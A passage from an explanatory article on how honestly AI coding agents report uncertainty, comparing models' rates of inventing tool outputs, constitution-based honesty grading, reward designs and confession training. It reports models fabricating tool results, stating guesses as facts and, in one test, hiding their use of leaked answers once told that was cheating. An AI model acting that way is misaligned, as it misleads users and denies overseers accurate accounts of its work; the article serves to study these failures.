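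Opus 4.8 improved on earlier models mainly by abstaining when uncertain. Mythos 5 scored higher on all four sets because it answered more questions correctly, but Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers on three of them. Which approach is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A wrong diagnosis that sends a programmer to the wrong file may well do more harm than an admission of ignorance. If one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and another gets 45 right and 15 wrong, both score 30 when each wrong answer loses one point. When each wrong answer loses three points, the first model scores −30 and the second scores 0.

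Two further tests come closer to debugging. In one, Anthropic gave the models 500 requests to run code, read a file or query a database, without giving them any tool for it. A model failed if it led the user to believe that it had used the tool and made up the output. In the other test, 500 prompts referred to something that wasn't there, such as an attachment that the user had forgotten. The table shows how often the models avoided inventing anything:

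| Model | Missing tools | Missing references |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

By these percentages, Mythos 5 invented a tool's output in about 65 of the 500 cases and Opus 4.8 in about 25. The gap is similar for missing references, and chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use because Anthropic built the missing-tool prompts from cases in which an older model, Opus 4.6, had failed.

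According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which helps when it knows the answer and hurts when the prompt lacks something essential. The results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 fit this trade-off, but those for Mythos Preview fit less well. Mythos Preview did slightly worse than Mythos 5 when tools were missing but best of all the models when references were missing, so a single tendency to answer can't explain both results. The comparison also doesn't show what in training caused the differences, because the models may differ in size, data and rewards, and Anthropic doesn't report an experiment that changes only one of these.

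An agent that has lost its connection to the database might invent a result when a programmer asks it for the three missing orders. The honest response is to say that it can't run the query. An invented empty result would look like proof that the copy was stale. The copy is stale in this case, but the agent would have concluded that without checking the database.

### Written norms and confessions

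Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the values and behaviour the company intends the model to have, and plays a central role in its training. The system card lists the questions Anthropic uses to judge whether a model follows the constitution. On honesty, the grader considers whether the model is truthful and calibrated, and whether it avoids "epistemic cowardice", which means being deliberately vague to avoid taking a position. The grader also considers whether the model recognises that caution has downsides. By these standards, a report that lists every conceivable cause with equal doubt would also fail.

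In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model created about 1,000 conversations based on 40 parts of the constitution, and another Claude model scored them on 15 qualities. Mythos 5 scored best or statistically tied for best on all 15, but in other Anthropic tests it invented tool outputs and stated guesses as facts. The conversations were artificial, and the grader may favour reasoning like its own. A high score for honesty in conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model has checked its claims during a long debugging session.

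OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of a question. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Damani and colleagues' reward produces the same order, if hedging means stating a confidence of 0.6 and no answer counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0:

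| Outcome | Right-or-wrong reward | Correctness minus the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 1 | 0.84 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | 0 | −0.36 |
| Confident wrong answer | 0 | −1 |

A reward that scores answers only as right or wrong gives a hedged answer the same score as a confident one, and a confident mistake the same score as no answer. A developer can therefore publish a norm about uncertainty and still train the model with a reward that doesn't support it. The norm also covers only how a model reports its answer, not which test an agent should run.

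OpenAI has also experimented with training models to confess. After its normal answer, the model writes a separate statement about whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. A grader rewards this statement only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. If admitting a hidden shortcut reduced that reward from 1 to 0, training would favour concealment. A result from Anthropic's test with leaked answers is consistent with this. When the instructions described using leaked information as cheating, all the Claude models became less likely to mention in their final explanation that they had used it.

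Confession training changes what a model discloses about its work but not how carefully it works. The agent in the shop might confess, "I read the schedule for the refresh, but I didn't open the job's log or search the copy." The programmer would then know what to check. But an agent that mistakes the schedule for proof that the refresh worked would see no shortcut to confess, so it could report honestly and the stale copy could still go undiscovered.
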